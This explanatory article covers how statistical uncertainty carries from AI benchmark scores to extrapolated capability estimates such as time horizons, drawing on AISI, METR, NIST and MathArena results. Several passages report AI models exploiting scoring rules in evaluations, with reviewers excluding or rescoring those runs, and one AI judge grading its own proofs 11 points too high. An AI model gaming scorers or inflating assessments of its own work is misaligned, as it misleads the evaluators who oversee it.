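# Carrying uncertainty from benchmark scores to extrapolated estimates of AI capability

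## From test results to claims about capability

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests on large language models and on agents, which are language models with tools that let them act on a computer over many steps. Each test produces a record of successes and failures. Published conclusions usually go further than this record, for example by assigning a model a general level of capability or placing it below some level of danger. These conclusions require calculation and extra assumptions, and both introduce error.

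Two results for Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, show the difference. That month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had directed the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

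METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, had tested an early version of the same AI model in March. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The estimate was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

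AISI's figure is a count, and anyone with the logs can check it. METR's is a calculation: METR fitted a curve to results on tasks of many lengths and read off the point where the curve crosses 50%. Only five of the 228 tasks were as long as 16 hours, and METR itself called measurements in that range unstable. (Its update of November 2026 added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).)

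The count is a direct observation of what happened in the testers' runs. The time horizon is a derived estimate, which evaluators calculate by fitting an equation, called a statistical model, to the scores. When the calculation extends to tasks, systems, numbers of attempts or dates outside the data, the result is an extrapolated estimate.

An evaluator who reports such numbers side by side has to decide which statements need a propagated standard error, meaning one calculated from the errors in all the inputs. The evaluator also has to decide how the report should mark the difference, so that readers don't mistake the sixteen hours for something METR's staff observed.

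### Items, runs and standard errors

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. A run is one attempt at an item. The benchmark score is usually the average result over all items, which for pass-or-fail items is the share that the AI model got right.

Take a benchmark of 100 items, one run on each, and an AI model that succeeds on 70. The score is 70%. A second test with 100 fresh items of the same kind might give 66% or 73%, because chance plays a part in which items the benchmark contains and, on some items, in whether the AI model succeeds. The standard error is the typical distance that such sampling puts between an estimate and its target quantity, the exact quantity that the claim is about. For a simple average it equals the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number:

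standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30) / √100 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 79%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the target quantity, provided the assumptions behind them hold. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

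The calculation also depends on which quantity is being estimated, and few score tables show this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two such quantities in a February 2026 statistical guide, summarised in its *New Report*. Benchmark accuracy is expected performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, while generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider population of similar items.

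Suppose that the AI model in the example always solves 60 of the 100 items, never solves 20, and solves the other 20 half the time. If the items stay fixed, only the last 20 can change the score between tests, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is √(20 × 0.25) / 100, or about 2.2 points. The standard error for generalized accuracy stays at 4.6 points, because a new set of items could contain more or fewer that the model never solves. Running every item ten times would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 4.1 for generalized accuracy, because repeated runs add no new items.

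Real test results show a similar pattern. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The steps from a score to a claim

Seven kinds of statement lie between the record of runs and a verdict on danger. Each adds an assumption of its own.

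1. **What happened in these runs.** "Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts" assumes only that the record is accurate and that the scorer counted the right things as success. Even this takes work: METR's reviewers look for runs in which an agent exploited the scoring rule instead of doing the task, and rescore them. The statement also holds for one version of the AI model. When AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved state of an AI model in training) under the same name, it finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

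2. **The expected score on the same items.** The claim now concerns the average that the AI model would reach if evaluators reran the same items without end. It assumes that the runs are independent draws under unchanged conditions, with the same checkpoint, tools and computing budget.

3. **The expected score on similar items.** This step assumes that the items behave like a random sample from a wider population that somebody can describe. NIST's results on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, show the cost: some pairs of AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. "Similar" can also be a narrow word. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of agents at work inside the company, estimated success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished AI models to users.

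4. **A capability number fitted to many benchmarks.** The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known case. The new assumption is that one equation, with an ability value for each AI model and a difficulty value for each test, describes how the scores arise. Psychologists built such equations for human examinations under the name item response theory. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that under such an equation two AI models with equal accuracy can receive different ability values if their errors fall on different items. They conclude that any score offered as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of what capability is.

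5. **A result on a measure that nobody ran.** On 7 April 2026, before METR had published a figure for Mythos Preview, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a time horizon of 16 hours from the AI model's scores elsewhere. Such a prediction assumes that the relation between two measures among earlier AI models also holds for the new one. METR's later figure agrees with his, though an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours would have agreed with many others.

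6. **A future level.** The assumption here is that the past rate of change continues, or changes in a way that the forecaster has specified. Small differences in the rate grow quickly. METR (2026) put the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 at 109 days with its older set of tasks and at 89 days with a newer one. Over one year the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 10, the faster by about 17.

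7. **A claim that a danger threshold is or is not crossed.** This assumes that the measured quantity stands for the danger in question, and that the chance of a wrong verdict is small enough to accept. Anthropic, for instance, set a line at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and stated in August 2026 that its AI models had not reached it, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR then examined the matter in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's AI models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a passage that The Indian Express quotes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval has room on both sides of two. And growth in benchmark scores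 is not the same quantity as the speed-up that AI causes, which is what the line refers to.

A standard error computed for one of these statements does not account for uncertainty in the assumption that the next one adds. If the 100 items in the example came from a single textbook, the interval of 61% to 79% would be reasonable for questions from that textbook, but it would not indicate whether the score predicts performance in laboratory work.

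### Sampling, systematic and model-form error

Sampling error arises because a test uses some items and runs rather than others. High and low results cancel more fully in an average as the sample grows, so the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. Sampling more of one thing, such as runs, reduces only the error from that source, as the ten repeated runs showed.

Systematic error pushes results in one direction, so averaging cannot cancel it. Jo and Wilson start from the classical formula of test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, and add terms for shifts that are not random:

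observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

Suppose that an awkward prompt format lowers the score of the AI model in the earlier example to 70%, from the 75% it would get under the intended conditions. With 100 items, the interval of 61% to 79% happens to include 75%. With 10,000 items, the standard error drops to about 0.46 points and the interval narrows to 69.1% to 70.9%, which excludes 75%.

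Whether a feature of a test counts as systematic error depends on what is being estimated. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that an AI model reads and writes) and expected performance to keep improving beyond that limit, so the result probably understates what Mythos Preview could do with a larger budget. The simulated network also lacked active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore probably overstates how well it would do against a guarded company network, and AISI wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Another thousand attempts under the same conditions would not correct either error.

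METR treats the time that humans need for each task as exactly known, although it is based on a few attempts or, for some tasks, on an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the results widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would be expected if the error multiplies every horizon by the same number, because that leaves the growth rate unchanged.

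Model-form error arises when the fitted equation has the wrong shape. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. In their fit, difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily elsewhere. By their estimate, moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results held back from the fit better than the straight-line version did, which is a good reason to take this flatter stretch seriously.

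More runs on the same tasks would locate METR's straight line more precisely, but the fit would still assume a straight line. An interval computed under one equation therefore leaves out how much the estimate varies across the equations a reasonable analyst might have chosen. In a March research note, METR (2026) found that most of the reasonable alternatives lower its recent 50% horizons, though they often raise the 80% ones. That month METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had inflated recent values by up to 20% and that more runs would not have removed.

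A different kind of data can reveal such errors even when more of the same data cannot. To collect it, evaluators can reword the prompts, raise the token budget or write new tasks. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, part of the shift in the estimates came from the change of tasks, and more runs on the old tasks would not have prevented it.

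## When an observed result needs no standard error

AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This count has no sampling error because it covers only those ten attempts, all of which AISI ran and logged.

The same 3 of 10 needs a standard error when someone uses it to make a claim beyond those ten attempts. "Mythos Preview finishes this attack about 30% of the time" also covers attempts that nobody has made, and ten more could easily produce one success or five. "Mythos Preview finishes about 30% of attacks of this kind" also covers simulations that AISI has not built. The observed count and both claims rest on the same ten logs, so whether a standard error is needed depends on the quantity being estimated.

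AISI's charts roughly follow this rule. Those for attack steps completed show the lowest and highest runs at each token budget, a range that only describes the runs. The time-horizon chart in AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has bands based on random resampling, because a time horizon is a claim about tasks beyond those in the test. AISI resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculated each AI model's horizon each time.

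### Two standard errors for one score

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formally defined NIST's two measures, benchmark accuracy (on the fixed items) and generalized accuracy (on all similar items). It estimated both for 22 large language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages).

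The two quantities have different standard errors even though the same average score estimates both. Suppose that a benchmark has n items, that evaluators run each item k times, and that the AI model solves a given item with probability p in any one run. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is then

for benchmark accuracy: mean of p(1 − p) / nk

for generalized accuracy: mean of p(1 − p) / nk + Var(p) / n.

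Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived the second formula by splitting the total variance into a part from the runs and a part from the choice of items. p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail run. It is largest when p is one half and zero when the AI model always or never succeeds. Var(p) measures how much p differs from item to item. It matters only if the benchmark could have contained other items, and more runs don't reduce it because it isn't divided by k.

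Suppose an AI model attempts 200 items five times each, and its probability p of solving an item is 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half. Its expected score is 60%. The mean of p(1 − p) is (0.09 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.15, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives a variance of 0.00015, so the standard error for benchmark accuracy is 1.2 points. The variance for generalized accuracy also includes Var(p) / 200. Every p is 0.3 away from the mean of 0.6, so Var(p) is 0.09 and this term is 0.00045. The total variance is 0.0006, which gives a standard error of √0.0006, or 2.4 points.

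| Runs per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Without limit | 0 | 2.1 points |

An analyst who treats the 1,000 runs as 1,000 independent results gets a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. That is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy. Miller warns against this pooling because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the population of questions.

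The choice of target can also decide whether one AI model beats another. Let a second AI model, with much the same spread of results, score four points higher on the 200 items. For benchmark accuracy the standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.2²), about 1.7 points, and a gap of more than 3.4 points counts as significant at the usual 5% level. For generalized accuracy the analyst can exploit the fact that both AI models faced the same items. If their values of p have a correlation of 0.5, part of the luck in the choice of items cancels out, and the standard error of the difference falls from 3.5 points to 2.7. But a gap must still exceed 5.4 points. The second AI model is better on these 200 items, and the data leave open whether it is better on items like them. The same arithmetic explains how pairs of AI models on GPQA-Diamond can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not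 in generalized accuracy, as NIST observed. (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired comparison to more than two AI models, with six of them and 1,497 questions as its real test case.)

How much repeated runs help depends on the balance between the two variance terms. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured that balance for 16 AI models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by 14% for the median AI model and by 23% for the most erratic one. The figure in the 200-item example is 39%, so the example makes repetition look more useful than it would be for these models. Their measurements cover only one benchmark and one randomness setting for the AI models' answers. Zhou and Wen still recommend two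 or three runs per item, because the interval for benchmark accuracy requires separating the two variance terms, which is impossible with a single run.

NIST found that tasks with the same score can differ in how much results vary between runs and between items. A set of the AI models it tested averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made of word problems about small tables and the other of arguments to judge as valid or invalid. Results on the table task varied less between runs of the same problem, but more between problems, than results on the argument task. More runs would therefore do less to improve an estimate of generalized accuracy on the table task, and that estimate needs new items instead.

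To separate the variance terms, NIST fitted a generalized linear mixed model, which treats each item's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution. The model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, but it required extra assumptions about the items. The fit also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models, so an evaluator who wants more items of the same difficulty can't rely on those labels to find them.

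### Whether a complete count needs an interval

In the early 1950s W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, distinguished enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study guides action on the things it counts, as when a city counts its schoolchildren to buy desks. A complete count answers this kind of question, apart from counting mistakes. An analytic study guides action on the process that produced those things. Even a complete count cannot fully answer an analytic question, because the question concerns cases still to come.

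Scores from a mathematics contest can raise both kinds of question. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing AI models on mathematics, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the six problems of the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 95.2%. A jury awarding a medal for those six problems would need no standard error. A mathematician choosing a model to help with next year's proofs has an analytic question, and MathArena's operators say that contests of this size cannot reliably rank AI models.

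Survey statistics puts the case against an interval into a formula. If a sample covers n members of a population of N, its standard error is

√(1 − n/N) × standard deviation / √n.

When the sample covers the whole population, the standard error is zero. On this finite-population view, an interval around a complete count treats a known value as uncertain. The opposing view treats the recorded outcomes as a sample from a superpopulation, a larger set of outcomes that the same causes could have produced. Deming and Frederick Stephan argued in 1941 that even a census is a sample in this sense when people use it to generalise.

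AI evaluators have defended both positions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, takes the superpopulation view throughout and treats any score on fixed items as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), the choice depends on the question being asked. The paper treats the fixed items as the target for a report on a published benchmark, a comparison on the same problems or an audit of an item bank, and the superpopulation as the target when the problems represent a wider range of tasks.

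The weak point of the superpopulation view is that evaluators rarely draw items at random from any population. Miller himself calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". MathArena's Apex benchmark has twelve contest problems from 2025, chosen because every AI model tested at the time had failed them. An interval for "problems like these" would refer to a population of problems that the AI models of August 2025 failed to solve, and it's unclear who would find that useful.

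In favour of *evalci*'s rule, hardly anyone reads a score table out of interest in those particular questions. As a default for score tables the rule seems right to me-

It fails, though, for a count that a report presents only as a count. Using an interval built for the superpopulation when the target is the fixed items merely makes the interval too wide, 2.4 points instead of 1.2 in the 200-item example. The opposite mistake is more serious because it makes a claim about similar items look twice as precise as it is.

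### One success, three in ten, none in ten

How well a small sample supports a claim depends heavily on whether the claim is that something can happen, that it happens at some rate, or that it does not happen.

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task. Mythos Preview was the first AI model to take over AISI's simulated network from start to finish, and one completed attempt would have established that as firmly as three. The success shows that the probability of a takeover under those conditions is above zero. This claim needs no interval because it doesn't estimate the probability.

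A claim about the attack's success rate needs much more evidence. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts runs from about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, three or more successes in ten would have only a 2.5% chance, and at the upper end, three or fewer would. AISI's count is therefore compatible with a true success rate of 10% or of 60%.

Comparisons between such counts are even less certain. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier one. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. The same success rates over 30 attempts each, 9 against 18, would have given a p-value of about 0.04. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but this is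 just as weak as evidence that it and the earlier checkpoint are equally capable.

Absence is the hardest of these claims to support. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on the technology that runs industrial equipment. Suppose that it had failed ten times in a row. The highest success rate that remains compatible with n failures and no success, at 95% confidence, is

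1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for ten failures is 26%. To push the bound below 1%, an evaluator would need 299 failures without a success.

In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which showed that this checkpoint can complete the task. Even if the older checkpoint had failed all 10 of its attempts, the difference would not have shown that the newer one was better at the task, because the p-value would be about 0.21. Ten failures would justify saying that a checkpoint "did not complete" the task, but they would be far too few to support "cannot complete", which claims that its success rate is zero.

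### Intervals for small and clustered samples

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of an average relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few results, the approximation fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, point out that the interval has zero width when an AI model gets everything right or everything wrong, and that it can extend below 0% or above 100%. With ten runs, it extends below 0% when one or two succeed.

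| Method | 95% interval for 0 of 10 | 95% interval for 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors either side | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0% to 28% | 11% to 61% |

The exact interval for 0 of 10 ends at 31%, above the 26% of the previous calculation, because only half of its 5% error applies to the upper end.

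Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known success rates to test how often such intervals contain the true rate. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap, the resampling method AISI used for its time horizons, also fell short. Wilson's interval, which adjusts the calculation for proportions, and the Bayesian interval both came close to their stated level. The exact interval tends to be too wide because it must contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

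The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, as that method assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates differently, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the conventional ones. They agree that the conventional interval works with thousands of items, so their advice conflicts with Miller's mainly on small benchmarks.

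The conventional formula misleads most when a model gets a perfect score on a few hard tasks. AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks contains six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The formula gives a standard error of zero, which is reasonable as a description of those six tasks. But if they were a random sample of long cyber tasks, the share of such tasks that the model solves reliably could still be as low as 61% (0.05^(1/6)).

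Items that belong together cause a different problem. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and an AI model that misreads the passage may miss them all. In 2024 Miller brought a remedy from the social sciences to AI evaluation, the clustered standard error:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (score of one item − mean) × (score of another − mean),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If items in a cluster succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

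Miller applied the clustered formula to results from Anthropic's AI models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. These corrections apply to generalized accuracy, where a new benchmark would contain new passages. Benchmark accuracy doesn't need them, because the passages stay the same and runs on different items are independent however closely the items are related. Bowyer and colleagues found that with only a few clusters, even the clustered formula was unreliable, and only a hierarchical Bayesian method produced intervals with their stated coverage.

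The results of AISI's attack simulation are also clustered. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its first ten attempts. An attempt that stalls early misses every later step, so the sample size is closer to ten than to the 320 steps in total.

### Errors in grading and set-up

One might object that no observation is direct, because somebody decided what counts as a success, wrote the software that ran the test and chose the prompt and tools, and may have got any of these wrong. On this view, "3 of 10" is as much an estimate as a time horizon is, and reporting it without error bars makes it look more reliable than it is.

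Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model exploited the scoring in tests of AI research skills in two ways not seen before in those tests. Anthropic excluded every trial in which its checks found a fault, and people reviewed every trial with a maximum score. Anthropic also discovered that a bug had limited some models to a fraction of the text they could take in at once. It reran the tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, published the updated scores and stated that the changes did not affect its earlier conclusions.

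A standard error would not have helped with either fault. Because of the bug, the wrong experiment was run, though its results were recorded accurately. Finding the fault, rerunning the test and telling readers did help. A claim is "direct" in this sense if it covers only the runs that took place, even if someone made a mistake in recording them.

Exclusions also need disclosure because they change the quantity reported. Imagine ten attempts with three honest successes, two successes by cheating and five failures. The result is 3 of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 3 of 8 if the evaluator drops the cheating attempts, and 5 of 10 if the evaluator accepts whatever the scorer accepted. Each count is correct under its own rule. METR has published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under three scorings.

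Such faults do the most damage to the claims that need the least statistics. One wrongly credited run hardly moves an average over 1,000 runs, but it can lead to a false claim that a model can do a task, and a poor set-up can lead to a false claim that it can't. When Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office-computing section, and AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. MathArena's operators try to catch set-up faults by first reproducing developers' reported scores, and whenever possible they publish their own only after explaining or resolving any discrepancy.

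If a check measures the size of a fault, the evaluator can correct for it and include the correction's uncertainty in the interval. In MathArena's grading of the 2026 olympiad, however, the correction needed would have differed from one AI model to the next. After human review, the proofs of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%. GPT-5.4 had also given them 47.0%, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, acting as the only judge, had given them 66.1%. Gemini marked its own proofs 11 points too high, while its marks for GPT-5.4's proofs matched the human-reviewed score exactly. An evaluator would therefore have had to check a sample of each AI model's work by hand.

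## How error is carried from scores to a calculated quantity

A surveyor finds the area of a rectangular field by measuring its length and width and multiplying them. The area is an indirect measurement because the surveyor calculates it from other measurements. Capability scores and time horizons are also indirect, because they are calculated from test results, so errors in those results carry over into them.

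The standard procedure for working out how much error in measurements carries over to a quantity calculated from them comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). In the late 1970s, nearly all the national measurement laboratories that answered an international inquiry wanted a common method, but they did not agree on one. The resulting guide first appeared in 1993 and was reprinted with corrections in 1995. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the current text, which has further minor corrections, as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

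### The law of propagation

Let y = f(x₁, x₂, …) be the calculated quantity. The GUM's law of propagation is

variance of y = Σ cᵢ² u(xᵢ)² + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard error of the input xᵢ. The sensitivity cᵢ is the partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ, which is how much y changes per unit change in xᵢ. The second sum runs over all pairs of inputs, and u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the covariance of their errors, which is positive if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

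Suppose the field is 100 metres long and 50 wide, with a standard error of 1 metre on each side. An extra metre of length adds 50 square metres and an extra metre of width adds 100. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the area is 50² + 100² = 12,500 and the standard error is 112 square metres. If the surveyor measured both sides with the same stretched tape, so that the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard error would rise to 50 + 100 = 150 square metres.

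AI models that take the same benchmark share errors. If the items are easier than the evaluator believes, the evaluator will overestimate every model's ability. Averaging the estimates doesn't reduce this error, however many models take the test, but subtracting one model's estimate from another's cancels it.

The GUM also classifies standard errors by how people estimate them. A Type A evaluation calculates the standard error from repeated observations. A Type B evaluation is a judgement based on other information, such as an instrument's specification or an expert's experience. If the expert can say only that the true value lies within a distance a of the estimate, the GUM treats every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard error of a/√3.

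AI evaluations usually report only Type A errors. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs each, reports intervals that cover the sampling of tasks, and acknowledges that they leave out errors by the judge or in the grading criteria. Suppose a score has a sampling error of 2.45 points, and people who checked the grading think it shifts the score by at most 3 points either way. The Type B error is then 3/√3 = 1.73 points, and the combined standard error is √(2.45² + 1.73²) = 3.0 points.

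Leaving out the 1.73 because it is an opinion amounts to assuming that the grading has no error, which is usually harder to defend. Calculated errors can also be poor estimates. According to the GUM, a standard deviation from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%. The GUM asks for a full list of components so that readers can remove the ones they don't trust, and reserves the term "confidence interval" for results whose components are all Type A.

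### The delta method and test ceilings

Statisticians call the law the delta method when the inputs are sample estimates. The analyst writes the calculated quantity as a function of the inputs, takes the derivatives at the estimated values and adds up the law's terms. The method approximates the function with a straight line through the estimate, so it fails where the function bends sharply within the range of likely errors.

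Ability scores bend sharply near the top of a test. The simplest ability score is the logit of the success rate p, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper limit. Its derivative is 1 / (p(1 − p)), so

standard error of ability = standard error of p / (p(1 − p)).

For a benchmark of 200 items with one run each, this gives:

| Score | Standard error of the score | Ability | Standard error of ability | Effect on ability of one more correct answer |
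|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5 points | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 2.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 97% | 1.2 points | 3.48 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 points | 5.29 | 1.00 | no finite value |

As a score nears the benchmark's maximum, its error bar shrinks while the error in the ability estimated from it grows, so a chart of raw scores makes the strongest AI models look the best measured. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences in its scores no longer separate AI models of different capability. The paper looks for the missing information by comparing transcripts of the benchmark runs with transcripts from AI models whose capability has already been estimated. The errors in those estimates carry over to the result.

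A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the delta method gives no answer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, moved scores of exactly 0% or 100% inward by 0.1 percentage points before fitting an ability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores. This adjustment gives a perfect score a logit of 6.9, and one half as large would give 7.6. The choice hardly affected Zhu's final result, a price index that draws on hundreds of AI models, but it would determine the estimate for a single AI model with a perfect score on a single benchmark.

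### A worked prediction

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the 50% time horizon of a new AI model that nobody has run on long tasks. The numbers in this example are invented. The model scores 60% on a benchmark, with a standard error of 2.45 points, the same as in the earlier example with 200 items and five runs of each. Its ability is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, with a standard error of 0.0245 / 0.24 = 0.102.

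The evaluator knows both the abilities and the time horizons of some older AI models and has fitted a straight line to them:

ln(horizon in hours) = −0.722 + 1.5 × (ability + 1.0).

The older AI models have an average ability of −1.0, where the line gives a horizon of 29 minutes. For the new model, the line gives −0.722 + 1.5 × 1.405 = 1.386, the logarithm of 4 hours. The standard error is 0.30 for the slope and 0.10 for the height of the line at the average ability. Individual models also scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the new model will probably fall a similar distance from it.

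| Source of error | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | (1.5 × 0.102)² | 0.023 | 8% |
| Slope of the line | (1.405 × 0.30)² | 0.178 | 59% |
| Height of the line | 0.10² | 0.010 | 3% |
| Scatter around the line | 0.30² | 0.090 | 30% |
| Total | | 0.301 | 100% |

The score's error alone would give a 95% interval of 3.0 to 5.4 hours. All the terms together give 1.4 to 11.7 hours. Running the benchmark until the score had no error would lower the upper end only to 11.2 hours.

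Error in the slope contributes most of the uncertainty because the new AI model's ability is far from that of the old ones. Standard errors like these would come from a line fitted to nine AI models whose abilities have a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the new model lies four standard deviations above their average. The 4 hours is therefore an extrapolated estimate. The table accounts for error in the slope, but it does not account for the possibility that the relation bends beyond the range of the nine models. Nine models are also too few to use a multiplier of 1.96. Student's t distribution, which allows for estimating the scatter from a small sample, raises the multiplier to about 2.3 and widens the interval to between 1.1 and 14 hours.

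The table has no covariance term because the errors in the slope and in the height at the average ability are uncorrelated. Statistical software usually reports the height at ability zero instead. In this example, that height has a standard error of 0.32, and its error has a correlation of 0.95 with the error in the slope. An evaluator who copies both standard errors from the output but forgets the covariance gets a range of 1.6 to 10.2 hours.

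The other mistake is to apply the delta method to hours instead of their logarithm. The standard error is then 4 × 0.549 = 2.2 hours, and the interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 hours. This interval includes negative times and stops well short of the true upper end, because the exponential function curves too much over such a wide range for the delta method's linear approximation to be accurate. Computing the interval in logarithms and then converting its endpoints to hours avoids both problems.

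### The bootstrap

Analysts calculate a time horizon by fitting a curve, and its derivatives can be tedious to work out. The bootstrap avoids the derivatives by simulating repeats of the test. For each repeat, the analyst draws a new data set of the same size from the original results, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst does this perhaps 1,000 times, redoes the whole calculation on each new data set, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the answers as the interval.

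Test results usually have layers, with runs inside tasks and tasks inside families of similar tasks. A bootstrap in layers, the kind METR uses for its time horizons, goes through them from the top:

1. Draw task families with replacement, as many as the original test had.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs with replacement.
4. Fit the curve to the result, record the answer and start again.

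Leaving out the top layer when resampling can make the standard error much too small. Suppose that 200 items, each run once, belong to 20 families of ten, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. For a score of 60%, resampling individual items gives a standard error of about 3.5 points instead of the correct 6.7.

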